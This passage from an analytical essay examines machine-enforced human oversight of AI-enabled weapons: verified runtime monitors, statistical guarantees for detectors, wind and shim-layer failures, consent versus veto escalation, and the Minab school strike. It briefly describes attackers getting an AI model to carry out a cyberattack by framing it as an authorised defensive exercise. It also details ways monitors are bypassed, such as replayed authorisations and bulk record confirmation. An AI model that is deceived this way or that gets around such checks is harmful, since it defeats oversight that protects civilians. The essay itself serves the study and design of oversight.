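A supplier who tests the detector on a range full of tanks will honestly report something like the first row, but the commander may be working in conditions like the third. For the middle row to reach 95%, the detector could wrongly flag only one of the 980 civilian objects, about a twentieth of the earlier rate.

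A second sensor with the same error rates would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first sensor's. Both sensors would flag about 18 of the military objects and, on average, 0.4 civilian ones. But a bus with the outline of a launcher may cause a false alarm on radar as well as on camera, and if such errors are shared, both sensors would flag more civilian objects than this calculation predicts.

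The air taxi's sensors can agree and still be wrong. Its copilot counts a position sensor as reliable if the sensor roughly agrees with at least one of the other two. Bhattacharyya and colleagues proved that the system never counts exactly one sensor as reliable, which follows because agreement always involves two sensors. In flight, however, one sensor may well be the only correct one. If the other two share an error, they agree with each other and the copilot rejects the correct one. An enemy can also cause errors, for instance by transmitting false GPS signals. If these shift the drone's measured position by 2 km, R1 can stay true while the drone is far outside its area.

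### The record of a school in Minab

A monitor also takes inputs from databases, which can go out of date. On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the elementary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound.

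There is good evidence that an outdated record played a part. In *Iran* (2026), Human Rights Watch relays a New York Times report that, according to the military's preliminary findings, officers at US Central Command created the target coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation later told the Los Angeles Times that an analyst had noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Commercial satellite images show that walls and entrances separated the school from the base by about 2017, and a 2018 image shows a soccer pitch and play markings.

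The targeting systems also carried warnings that some records were old and needed review. Senior commanders approved some strikes anyway, and two sources gave "expediency" as the reason, according to a CNN report that Straight Arrow News summarised in *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Citing the same report, Aydogan (2026) adds in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* that analysts updated mobile and more threatening sites first, so fixed sites like this one went largely unchecked.

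AI's role is less clear. The officials told the Los Angeles Times that some staff relied too much on Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's AI-enabled targeting software, and expected it to flag stale information. The officials count this over-reliance among several causes, but their account does not establish that a fault in the AI caused the strike. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Most of these sources are anonymous, and the Pentagon had not published its findings by October. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, in The Straits Times, reports that officials intended to wait until after the elections.

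A monitor that used the same database would have had the same problem, though nobody has suggested that one checked this strike. R2 would have been true for the shot because the school was missing from the list of protected sites. A rule requiring that there be no contrary report would also have passed, because the analyst's note was in another system.

A machine can at least check a record's age. A rule might require that somebody has confirmed the target's record within the last 90 days:

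fire(t) → ◆≤90 days confirm(t)

This would turn an ignored warning into a refusal, but it would also delay many strikes. US forces hit more than 1,000 Iranian targets in the first 24 hours, and according to Aydogan's account of the CNN report, much of the intelligence behind the war's opening targets was over ten years old. A commander in a hurry would be tempted to have staff confirm old records in bulk, which would give each record a recent date and let it pass the monitor. Requiring every confirmation to cite a new satellite image would make this harder, though the person confirming the record would still have to recognise what the image showed.

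### Statistical guarantees for learned perception

Nobody can prove that a neural detector recognises every ambulance, but statistics can support a weaker guarantee. *Conformal prediction* uses examples with known answers to set an alarm threshold so that the probability of missing a new case stays below a chosen limit ε.

Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, used it to warn test pilots before a manoeuvre becomes dangerous. Their method works as follows:

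1. Simulate an aircraft with uncertain characteristics until 50 flights have become unsafe, which here means a sideways acceleration of at least 0.5 g.
2. For each of these flights, use the readings from a quarter of a second before the failure to predict the aircraft's state at the failure.
3. Give each prediction a score, which is lower the closer the prediction is to other unsafe examples and the further it is from safe ones.
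4. Sort the N = 50 scores from lowest to highest and set the threshold at number k, where k is (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up.
5. In flight, sound the alarm whenever the current score is at or below the threshold.

For ε = 10%, k is 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, rounded up to 46. If a new unsafe flight resembles the 50 old ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 places among theirs. It triggers the alarm in 46 of those places, so the chance of a warning is at least 46/51, or 90.2%. This holds however the scores are distributed. With only 50 unsafe flights, though, the limit on missed warnings cannot go below 1/51, or about 2%. A limit of one miss in 1,000 requires 999 unsafe flights.

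The team tested the method on 500 simulated flights, repeating the whole procedure with ten sets of examples, and the average miss rate stayed below the limit. They describe the work as a proof of concept. It covers one manoeuvre in a simple flight model, and a quarter of a second is barely enough time for a pilot to react.

The phrase "equally likely" carries the main assumption, which statisticians call *exchangeability*: the new case and the old ones could swap places without changing the odds. In the flight tests, this means treating the real aircraft as one more random draw from the simulator. On a battlefield the assumption is much harder to defend. Suppose engineers calibrate a detector on images of ambulances so that it misses at most 5% of them. The war then brings snow, smoke, bomb damage and foreign vehicle types. If a share δ of the ambulances differs from those in the calibration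 images, the guarantee covers only the others, and the overall miss rate can be as high as

(1 − δ) × ε + δ

With ε = 5% and δ = 20%, the upper limit on the miss rate is 24%. The true rate may be much lower, because the detector will probably recognise some of the unfamiliar ambulances. When the detector looks for enemy launchers, though, the enemy will try to push the miss rate towards the limit by hiding launchers in ways the calibration images don't include.

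The guarantee also holds only on average. A detector that misses 1% of ambulances by day and 9% by night meets a 5% limit if half of the ambulances appear at night, but a unit that fights only at night faces the 9% miss rate. Calibration also doesn't solve the problem of the 1,000 objects. Even if engineers used civilian examples to guarantee that the detector wrongly flags at most 2% of civilian objects, half of its flags could be wrong where military objects are rare.

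Zheng and colleagues suggest that perception software should state the conditions under which each error bound holds, and report "unknown" when those conditions no longer hold. They point to recent conformal bounds that vary with the state of the system, which could separate day from night. A monitor could then treat "unknown" as a reason not to fire. But some program has to detect the change in conditions. A clock is enough to detect nightfall, while a new kind of camouflage net may go unnoticed because the detector has never been given an example of it.

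### A tailwind

The proof that the drone stays inside its area assumes still air, and its 481 m margin fails in an ordinary wind. If the drone flies straight at the boundary with a 10 m/s wind behind it, it still moves through the air at 50 m/s but approaches the boundary at 60 m/s.

Turning through 90 degrees is no longer enough, because a drone flying parallel to the boundary still drifts towards it at 10 m/s. The approach ends only when the drone's own motion away from the boundary cancels the wind. For a turn through the angle θ, that happens when

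50 × cos θ = −10

which gives θ = 101.5 degrees. At the usual 30 degrees of bank, with its turning radius of 441.4 m, the turn takes 15.6 seconds. The distances towards the boundary are:

- 441.4 × sin 101.5° = 432.5 m from the turn itself
- 156.4 m of drift during the turn
- 60 × 0.6 = 36 m during the delay before the turn begins
- 10 m for the position error

The total is about 635 m, so a drone that starts its response at 481 m can end up 154 m outside the area. The proof and the code contain no mistakes, and the monitor may have evaluated its condition correctly.

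If the drone approaches the opposite boundary against the wind, it needs only about 346 m. A designer who doesn't know the wind's direction has to use 635 m on every side. A drone that always keeps that distance loses about 18% of the area, up from 14%.

Wind is a bigger problem for the circling fallback. The proof depends on the drone staying on one circle inside the area. But at a constant bank angle, the circle drifts downwind by about 555 m per lap, so no fixed margin is enough if the drone keeps circling. To stay over the same ground, the drone has to bank more steeply when flying with the wind and less steeply against it. If the bank angle is limited to 30 degrees, the circle also needs a radius of about 636 m.

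Designers can prove the new fallback safe for every steady wind up to 10 m/s. The proof then depends on the wind never exceeding 10 m/s, which at least gives the commander a figure to compare with the forecast. In a 15 m/s wind, the head-on margin would have to be about 718 m.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues faced the same choice about what to leave out of a model. Their tool searched for any sequence of events that broke a requirement. Without information about the aircraft, it found, among others, a case where the altitude stayed at zero at full throttle, so they added relationships taken from a flight simulator. In another case, a sensor failed and recovered before the copilot had diagnosed the fault. That may be unlikely in an air taxi, but an enemy can cause it by switching a jammer on and off, so a military designer should keep it in the model.

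### An operator who always answers

The air taxi's model also includes its human pilot. When the copilot reports an unreliable sensor, the model requires the pilot to agree or disagree at the next step, and the copilot changes sensors only if the pilot agrees. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can place requirements on a person in the usual sense, so they treat the pilot's prompt answer as expected behaviour, which they could test in a simulator.

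They then proved nine properties of the pilot and copilot as a team. One, that the operator responds to the copilot's alerts, repeats the assumption. A more useful one is that if the aircraft is navigating with a sensor the copilot has found unreliable, then either the pilot disagreed with the copilot, the sensor has only just failed, or no reliable sensor was available a step earlier.

Now suppose the pilot is too busy to answer:

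- At step 1, the GPS fails and the copilot reports it. The property holds because the failure is new.
- At step 2, the pilot has said nothing, so the copilot keeps using the GPS. The failure is no longer new, the pilot has not disagreed, and another sensor was available. The property is false.

The copilot has followed its rules, but the aircraft is still navigating with the faulty sensor. The researchers leave late and missing replies to future work. They state the result fairly: the team has these properties if both the software and the operator meet their requirements.

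R3 doesn't have this weakness, because it keeps the operator in the loop. If the operator never answers, the force may lose a target, but the formula still holds. With a supervisor on the loop, any proof that the supervisor will stop the weapon's wrong shots has to assume that the supervisor replies in time. If the weapon allows four seconds and the supervisor needs five, that assumption fails even if the software works correctly.

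A proof of R3 also leaves open whether the operator's decisions are good. An operator who approves every request still satisfies the formula, and people tend to accept a machine's advice.

### Bugs at the edges of verified systems

The fourth premise fails when an action can bypass the monitor, as Kekatos and colleagues found when a forbidden effect was possible through unchecked tools. Similarly, in the air taxi, the program that handled calculations and the interface also processed the pilot's "agree" or "disagree". The copilot's own rules had no response to it, so a proof about those rules would have left out the pilot's decision. In another case, the design required the copilot to check that a replacement sensor was reliable before recommending it, but the software skipped the check. The proof about the design was sound but did not apply to the software running on the aircraft.

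For the vehicle, engineers can narrow the question by wiring the gun so that only the monitor's computer can close the firing circuit. Someone then has to inspect the wiring, both at first and after every repair.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known evidence on the trusted base. A distributed system runs on several computers that must stay consistent while exchanging messages over a network. Through testing and code review, the researchers found 16 bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three such systems with machine-checked proofs. Some bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results, and some invalidated the guarantees that the proofs were supposed to give.

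Researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs in formally verified distributed systems and found none in the verified protocols, the procedures by which the computers coordinate, according to Faria (2017) in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a mailing-list discussion of the study. The bugs they found were in the specifications, the tools and the *shim layer*, which is unverified code that connects the verified part to the rest of the computer.

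The drone also needs a shim layer, for example to read the GPS receiver and pass the position to the monitor. If that code delivers a position that is two seconds old, the drone is 100 m from the position the monitor uses. The monitor's margin allows for a delay of only 0.6 seconds, so the R1 check would start the turn too late even though it is verified.

Engineers can also verify this sort of code, but that proof depends on further assumptions. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) describes a language for verified drivers, the programs that operate hardware such as a network card. The proof of its compiler assumes that the program that checked the proof is correct, that the processor follows its published specification, and that an unverified tool correctly joins the driver to other code. No single theorem yet connects the proof about the driver to the proof about the compiler.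 Verification can also contain errors. *Cerisier* (2026) notes that other researchers found several in the verification of VRASED, a system that lets a remote party check what software a simple device is running.

### What proof removes

Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, in contrast to what they found in unverified ones. The protocols are the hardest part of the verified systems to get right, so the 16 bugs do not show that proof merely moves errors around. Jones (2017), replying to Faria, objects that this contrast with unverified systems is the wrong comparison, because the useful question is which method produces the most reliable software for the same effort. The objection is fair, and answering it requires a comparison with systems whose developers put as much effort into testing.

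The CHERIoT-Ibex processor limits each program's memory access in hardware, which could help to prevent an AI from accessing the software that monitors it. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (2025) reports around 30 bugs in the design, including some that an attacker could exploit to gain more access than a program should have. According to the researchers, intensive simulation would have revealed some of them. Many of the more interesting bugs appear only when several instructions interact, so testers would probably have missed them.

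Proof works best on small, critical programs, such as a monitor. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) concludes from seL4 that proof can remove entire classes of programming error from such components. Reading or writing outside a program's own memory is one such class. If the proof covers it, testers no longer have to look for it in the verified code.

A proof also shows reviewers which assumptions to check next. *Granite* (2026), a method for verifying processors, lists what its users still have to trust, including about 700 lines of specification, models of the memory and the outside world, and the program that checks the proof. The list omits the processor's circuit design because the proof covers it. For R1, the assumptions include still air, a delay of at most 0.6 seconds, a position error of at most 10 m and a bank of 30 degrees. In an afternoon, a test crew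 can measure each of these and discover the problem with the wind.

Testing alone would take far longer. Under the confidence interval that Kekatos and colleagues use, the drone would have to complete about 38,000 flights without a breach to show that it leaves its area on fewer than one flight in 10,000. The result would apply only to conditions like those in the tests, and the enemy could look for conditions the tests didn't cover.

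The five premises also help a force decide where to spend its money. If p₁ to p₅ are the probabilities that each premise fails in a given engagement, then

probability that the node breaks the commander's rule ≤ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅

This holds even if the failures are related. Suppose the inputs are wrong in one engagement out of 20 and each of the other four premises fails in one out of 10,000. The limit is then 5.04%. Making the formula, the flight model, the wiring and the trusted base perfect would reduce it to 5%, while halving the errors in the inputs would reduce it to 2.54%. In that case, the next improvement should be to the detector and the target records.

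## Escalation to a human as an enforced rule

Nobody can prove that a detector's flags or a target record are correct, so R3 has a person look at the target before the vehicle fires. Escalation, the procedure that brings in the person, has five parts:

- a *trigger*, the condition under which the monitor holds an action;
- a *hold*, during which the node may not carry out the action;
- a *question* to a person about that action;
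- a *deadline*, at which the hold ends;
- an *action on silence*, which the node takes if the deadline passes without an answer.

An escalation rule for office software can consist of a trigger, a hold and a question to a person. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) mentions LangGraph, a toolkit for building AI agents, whose interrupt function suspends an agent so that a person can review a critical action. An agent that pays invoices can wait over a weekend for the answer. The surveillance drone flies 3 km in a minute, so its rule also needs a deadline and a safe action to take if no answer arrives in time.

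Burak Oktenli, a researcher in Washington, proposed a military version in a June 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He starts from a cyberattack that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025. The intruders got an AI model to do most of the work of attacking about thirty organisations by presenting it as an authorised defensive exercise. Oktenli concludes that safeguards inside a model share the model's blind spots, so the binding check on authority belongs outside it, at the point of action, and preferably in hardware that the AI doesn't control. Under his proposal, the system could reposition or collect more sensor data on its own. Before a high-stakes action, it would wait a limited time for authorisation and abort if none arrived. The essay offers no prototype or test results, but R3 has the same structure.

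### A question a person can answer

The question has to describe one action clearly enough for a person to judge it in seconds. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, list ways this can fail for a hypothetical AI that advises air traffic controllers on landing order. The recommendation may keep changing while the controller reads it, make no sense to them, or take too long to understand. The vehicle's monitor can at least prevent the changes by giving each request a number and a fixed target. If the AI switches to another target, the monitor closes the request and the AI has to start again.

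The rule must also make clear what counts as approval to fire. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a US policy group, describes two accidents with the Patriot air-defence system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. After a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado jet, the US Army had crews keep their launchers on standby so that firing would need a deliberate human step. Later, a tactical director ordered launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare, but the system engaged automatically and shot down another friendly aircraft. Under R3, only a signed authorisation that names the target counts as approval, so an order to load or aim the gun can't release a shot.

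The person also needs information that the node lacks. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two situations leave the same record but require different verdicts, a monitor that reads only the system's own record can't be right about both. The same reasoning applies to an operator who sees only what the node sends. If a launcher and a good decoy look identical to the drone's camera, the operator can't tell them apart by studying the picture for twenty seconds, but a recent satellite image or a call to a neighbouring unit might help.

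### R3 as a formula

With its time limit and its signature requirement written out, R3 is

fire(t) → for some h in H: ◆≤120 s authorise(h, t), with no shot at t since

Here t is the target and H is the list of people whose signatures the monitor accepts. No node is on the list, because a rule that accepted any signer other than the firing node would let two armed vehicles authorise each other. Each person signs with a secret key, and the vehicle carries only the matching public keys, so it can verify signatures but not produce them.

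A monitor can enforce this rule because, when the vehicle asks to fire, the record already contains everything the formula refers to, and the monitor can refuse the shot. Khoury and Hallé (2015), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, classify actions by whether a monitor can block them, insert them, both or neither. They count a user's input among the actions a monitor can block but not insert. They also quote an earlier observation by Ligatti and colleagues that a monitor may be unable to insert an action because it lacks a secret key. That inability is an advantage for R3, since a monitor that could supply a missing authorisation would defeat the purpose of asking for one.

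For the same reason, no monitor can guarantee an answer. "Every request eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property. "A person answers within 30 seconds" is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it, just as it can't enforce Schneider's limit on waiting times, because it can't stop time from passing.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, contrasts a deadline of this kind with a rule that forbids logins for three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce the login rule by blocking logins until the three units have passed. The monitor enforces R3 the same way, by blocking shots until an authorisation arrives.

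The designer can instead require a rule that the monitor can carry out by itself. If no valid authorisation has arrived 30 seconds after a request, the monitor closes the request and takes the fallback action. This guarantees that every hold ends, though it may end without an answer.

### Twenty-four seconds

Suppose a message takes 2 seconds to cross the link in either direction and the operator needs 20 seconds to review a request. The escalation then takes 2 + 20 + 2 = 24 seconds, which is within a 30-second deadline.

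| Seconds after the request | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The vehicle's AI asks to fire at a launcher. The monitor holds the shot and sends the question. |
| 2 | The question appears on the operator's screen. |
| 22 | The operator signs the authorisation. |
| 24 | The authorisation reaches the vehicle. The monitor checks it and allows the shot. |
| 30 | Any request still without an answer expires. |
| 142 | The authorisation expires, 120 seconds after the operator signed it. |

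The operator has at most 26 seconds to answer, because the last two seconds of the hold are spent sending the answer back. The countdown on the screen should therefore start at 26. In that time the drone flies 1.2 km, a little less than half of its 55-second circle, and can keep its camera on the launcher. The vehicle can aim during the hold, so if aiming takes 15 seconds, escalation delays the shot by only 9 seconds.

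If jamming cuts the link, the deadline passes and the vehicle aborts. It can't detect whether the operator ignored the question, never received it or sent an answer that got lost, but it aborts in all three cases.

A one-way jam is harder to handle. If the enemy jams only the vehicle's receiver, the operator sees the question, signs at 22 seconds and may assume that the shot went ahead, but the vehicle aborts at 30 seconds. Suppose the enemy has recorded the operator's message and retransmits it at 60 seconds. The signature is genuine and valid for another 82 seconds, so the formula would allow a shot that the vehicle aborted 30 seconds earlier. To prevent this, each authorisation should carry the number of its request, and the monitor should accept it only while that request is open.

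The situation can also change after the operator signs. A launcher 2 km from the clinic, driving towards it at 15 m/s, enters the 1 km circle after 67 seconds, well before the authorisation expires. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* argues that, in general, software should evaluate a permission when someone uses it, because the conditions that justified granting it may no longer hold. The vehicle should therefore check R2 again at the moment of firing. In a second essay for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli also proposes cancelling a permission if the target track, the navigation data or the AI model behind it has changed. If the drone loses the launcher behind a building for ten seconds, the truck that comes out may be a different one.

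### What silence means

R3 asks for consent, so silence means no. With a veto, silence means yes, and the rule becomes roughly

fire(t) → the node asked about t at least 30 s ago, and nobody has refused since

A monitor can enforce this formula as strictly as R3, because it can also check the record for the absence of a refusal. A supplier who promises "machine-enforced human oversight" could mean either rule, but the two have different consequences when the link fails.

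Suppose a vehicle makes 100 requests to fire, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. The link to the operator fails 30% of the time, regardless of whether the request is right, and the operator always judges correctly when reached.

| Rule | Right shots fired | Right shots lost | Wrong shots fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | 63 | 27 | 0 |
| Veto | 90 | 0 | 3 |

Consent prevents 27 right shots and 3 wrong ones, a ratio of nine to one. More jamming raises both numbers but doesn't change the ratio, which depends only on the mix of right and wrong requests. Consent is the better rule if a wrong shot is more than nine times as bad as losing a right one. With the detector from the earlier example, which flagged 19 military objects and about 20 civilian ones, the ratio falls below one. Consent would then be better even if hitting a civilian bus were no worse than missing a launcher.

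### When to ask

R3 has the simplest trigger, which is any command that fires the weapon. Designers can use others as well.

| Trigger | Example | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | The action uses force | A firing command missing from the monitor's list |
| Low confidence | The detector's score is below 0.8 | Confident mistakes |
| Sensor disagreement | The camera detects a launcher and the radar a bus | Errors that both sensors share |
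| Presumptive violation | A word list finds "ammunition" in a medical flight's manifest | Wording that the list doesn't contain |
| Schedule | Thirteen steps since the last check | Errors between checks |

Oktenli's June essay grades stakes more finely, requiring more authority for the same action near protected civilian infrastructure than elsewhere. The system then asks a human less often, but it has to classify its target correctly. The school in Minab was still listed as a military facility in the main targeting database, so a trigger that relied on the database would have treated it as an ordinary target. R3 requires the system to ask a human before every shot, so it doesn't depend on that classification.

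A rule that escalates to a human when confidence is low can use the score the detector already produces, but it would miss errors made with high confidence. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that a targeting model can make such errors when it moves to a new environment. The group cites Maven's early computer vision, which had been trained mainly on Middle Eastern data and was of little use in Ukraine until its developers added local imagery.

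If a score wavers around the threshold, for example between 0.79 and 0.81, the node's permission to act without asking will switch on and off. An enemy could cause this deliberately by pulsing a jammer. Oktenli's second essay recommends hysteresis, the same remedy as for Simplex. The node regains a permission only after the evidence has stayed good for some time, or after new input from an operator.

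These extra triggers are useful for actions short of force, such as taking a route that passes close to a protected site. For force, they should only add checks, so a high score or agreement between two sensors should never exempt the vehicle from R3. Every extra trigger also sends more questions to the operator, who may already have a queue of them.

### Checks during a long task

A question at the moment of firing comes late if the drone has been following the wrong truck for twenty minutes. Li and colleagues give a way to space routine human checks over a long task. They divide the task into steps and assume that each step is correct with a probability of at least p, provided that all the earlier ones were. The chance that L steps in a row are all correct is then at least p^L. If that chance must not fall below a target τ, the largest permitted number of steps between checks is

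L* = ln τ / ln p, rounded down

With p = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, this gives 13 steps. Raising the target to 0.9 reduces it to two.

The result also depends on how well the checks work. For a task of 100 steps with a check every 13, the researchers calculate that if each check has a 99% chance of repairing an existing error, the risk that at least one check leaves an error in place is at most 3.8%. If a tired operator repairs only 80% of errors, that upper limit rises to 56%. The researchers present their values as illustrations, and a force would have to measure its own.

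A target of 0.5 means up to half of the stretches between checks may contain an error, which is tolerable only if the node can undo the consequences. Li and colleagues therefore also want a check before every serious irreversible action, even if a routine check has just taken place, and automatic safeguards where events move too fast for a person. R3 provides the check before an irreversible action, while routine checks would catch the wrong truck earlier, when a change of course is enough to correct the mistake.

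### A legal minimum of five seconds

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the requirement when a mission needed it, but would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt.

The five-second minimum comes mostly from research on drivers who take back control from an automated car. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* summarises this research as showing that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of the situation, and that their understanding improves until about seven. The group acknowledges that driving is only an analogy. It also cites the Tornado case, in which the Patriot operator had less than ten seconds, but admits that this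 doesn't prove a five-second minimum would have prevented the accident. If the operator had eight seconds, for example, the engagement would have complied with the proposed law.

If a five-second window starts when the AI makes its recommendation, the operator has one second to respond, because messages over the vehicle's link take four seconds. The law would have to start the window when the question appears on the operator's screen.

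A minimum time for the operator to respond also doesn't settle whether the weapon may fire if the operator says nothing. The group intends the minimum to make human approval the normal case and full autonomy an exception that needs a justification. But a weapon that waits five seconds and then fires unless somebody objects would also meet a five-second minimum. To guarantee human approval, the law would have to state that the weapon may not fire without it.

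### The objection from tempo

Critics of mandatory escalation argue that war moves too fast for it. Their argument has four premises:

1. Some threats and targets leave less time than a person needs to answer.
2. A node that waits will lose those targets or be hit by those threats.
3. An enemy whose weapons don't wait gains an advantage from every pause.
4. In defence, holding fire can kill the people under attack, so aborting is not a safe response to silence.

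They conclude that a force with mandatory escalation will lose battles and lives that it could have saved.

The first premise is true of some threats. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 300 m away at 250 m/s arrives in 1.2 seconds, before the question reaches the operator. Active protection systems such as Trophy and Iron Fist, which destroy such rockets just before they hit a vehicle, react in milliseconds. But a launcher parked for several minutes while its crew reloads leaves time for a 24-second exchange. The policy group quotes Scharre making the same point in earlier work. Homing weapons already steer themselves, so in many cases a person only has to authorise the target, which takes little time.

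The second premise is strongest under jamming, because a weapon that needs human consent can't fire when the signal is blocked. Oktenli replies that firing anyway would treat uncertainty as permission. He would let the weapon keep every permission that doesn't depend on the missing evidence, so it could still track, reposition and relay data. This limits the loss, but an enemy launcher could still fire while the vehicle is only allowed to watch it.

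Americans for Responsible Innovation concedes the third premise, writing that a five-second floor will be a disadvantage if China or Russia fields weapons that engage at machine speed. It answers that US systems already cope with slow links, and that even Aegis and Patriot leave their supervisors a few seconds. These examples show that forces can tolerate some delay, but not how many engagements another five seconds would lose, and the group gives no estimate.

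The fourth premise is the most harmful, because R3 relies on inaction being the safe choice. Suppose 99 out of every 100 objects that a defensive system selects to shoot down are incoming missiles. By the earlier calculation, requiring consent is the better rule only if one wrong interception is more than 99 times as bad as a missile getting through, which it usually won't be for a ship with 300 people on board.

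The conclusion therefore holds for defence against incoming munitions, but it doesn't follow for strikes on vehicles, buildings and people, where there is often time to ask a human and a wrong shot may hit a school. The hard cases lie between the two. If gunmen ambush soldiers beside the vehicle while the link is down, the soldiers may need its gun within seconds, but the AI could confuse the gunmen with civilians.

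### Different defaults for defence

One reply to the objection is to treat a human's silence as approval for defensive interceptions, or not to ask at all, while still requiring consent for everything else. The policy group limits this exception to systems that engage incoming munitions rather than people or platforms.

The label "defensive" is too loose for a monitor, since destroying a launcher also defends whoever its rockets would have hit. An exemption based on the type of target is better, but it fails if the system misidentifies the target, as the Patriot system did in the Tornado accident when it took the jet for an incoming missile. At very short range, a designer can rely on measurements instead. For example, the vehicle could fire an interceptor without human approval at any object that is less than 500 m away, approaching at more than 150 m/s and on course to hit the vehicle.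 A car or a person on foot can't meet those conditions. These conditions would be much less useful for a system like Patriot, which has to fire at long range, where a jet and a missile are easier to confuse.

### Permission in advance

A commander can also make a decision in advance, before the node needs to escalate it. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes an *advance control directive*, a signed document that governs an autonomous system while no person can intervene. The commander prepares it with lawyers, technical experts and experienced operators. They simulate possible missions, slowing down the fast ones and speeding up the slow ones so that people can follow every decision. The directive sets out the authorised missions, the terrain and weather they assume, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what. During the mission, the system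 compares what it senses with the scenarios in the directive.

Devitt gives uncontroversial examples, such as robots that search a tunnel for trapped miners, and does not endorse any particular weapon. Devitt claims only that if an autonomous weapon is justified at all, it should have such a directive.

The idea comes from medicine, where people write advance care directives for a time when they can no longer decide. Devitt acknowledges ample evidence that these documents fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and nobody can foresee every combination of illness and treatment. Devitt answers that a machine's functions, unlike a patient's illness, can be restricted to a few that people can plan for. Another difference weakens the analogy. Care directives began as a way for patients to refuse treatment for themselves, whereas a commander's directive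 can permit harm to others and, if it is wrong, may lead to the deaths of people who never signed it.

This is a reason to keep the permitted class narrow. A commander who expects to lose the link might allow the vehicle to return fire at any vehicle that its radar has tracked launching a rocket within the last 60 seconds. The permission might expire at 18:00, allow at most two shots, and leave R1 and R2 in force. Few civilian vehicles could meet the condition by accident, because civilian vehicles don't launch rockets. Permission to fire at whatever the detector flags as military would cover all 39 flagged objects in the earlier example, about 20 of them civilian.

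Both permissions have the form

fire(t) → t belongs to class C, and for some h in H: ◆≤12 h authorise(h, C)

In R3 the person authorises target t, but here the person authorises C and the node decides whether t belongs to C. No one holds the action or asks about t, so this is no longer escalation, even though the record contains a genuine human signature. Directive 3000.09 draws a similar line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons.

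| Permission signed before the link fails | Who identifies this target? | Does it satisfy R3? |
|---|---|---|
| This launcher, for 120 seconds | The person | Yes |
| This launcher, until 18:00 | The person, perhaps hours earlier | No, the permission is too old |
| Any vehicle that radar has tracked launching a rocket | The node, from a measurement | No |
| Anything the detector flags as military | The node's detector | No |

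The launcher with a permission until 18:00 is a borderline case. If the drone never loses sight of it, the person's choice of target still stands, but nobody has considered whether a school bus has since parked beside it. If the drone loses sight of the launcher, the node has to recognise it again, and the permission works like a permission for a class of targets.

A force may decide that it needs class permissions, especially when it expects heavy jamming. If so, it should write them as separate exceptions to R3, recorded under their own name. Otherwise a commander could truthfully report that every shot had a signed human authorisation, even though no person had considered the target for some of them.

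## Whether the person asked can decide

R3 tests only for a signature. An operator might sign after studying the launcher and checking a recent satellite image, or just because the last fifty requests were fine. The second operator has approved the request without deciding. One test of whether an operator decided is whether the answer depended on the target, so that they would have refused if the launcher had been a bus.

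Deciding needs four things:

- time to look at the request and think about it;
- information that does not come from the AI making the request;
- competence, which includes knowing how the AI tends to fail;
- real freedom to refuse.

In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish, who work at a British defence laboratory, describe six dimensions of human control that a NATO team worked out, each a matter of degree. The dimensions cover similar ground and add that the person must be able to change what the system does and predict how it will behave. Boardman and McNeish also report the term "nominal human control" from the UN talks on autonomous weapons. It describes a person whose main function is to satisfy a policy or take the blame, and who has too little time, understanding or power to affect the result.

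### Forty nodes and one operator

Suppose a force has forty nodes and each escalates three times an hour, for a total of 120 requests an hour. Few of these would be requests to fire, since the extra triggers, such as low confidence and disagreement between sensors, also send questions. At 60 seconds each, the requests make 120 minutes of work, enough to fully occupy two operators for the hour. In practice, two operators would fall behind, because requests arrive unevenly and operators with no spare time can't clear a backlog. A 60-second review is also too long for the vehicle, whose hold ends after 30 seconds. With 2 seconds on the link each way, the answer takes 64 seconds even if no other requests are waiting.

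So the designers cut the review to 20 seconds. One operator now has 40 minutes of work an hour and is busy two thirds of the time, which looks comfortable. But requests still queue. In the standard model, where requests arrive at random and review times vary (technically, both follow exponential distributions), the average wait before review is

wait = S × ρ / (1 − ρ)

where S is the average review time and ρ is the share of time the operator is busy. With S = 20 seconds and ρ = 2/3, the wait is 40 seconds. Adding the review and the link gives 40 + 20 + 4 = 64 seconds, the same as for a 60-second review with no queue. The operator just spends two thirds of the minute on other people's requests.

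To meet the deadline, the operator must finish within 26 seconds of the question appearing, which in this model happens for 1 − e^(−26/60), or 35%, of requests. If the software deletes each request when it expires, so that the operator spends no time on expired ones, about 38% still go unanswered. If every review took exactly 20 seconds, the wait would halve, but the average answer would still take 44 seconds.

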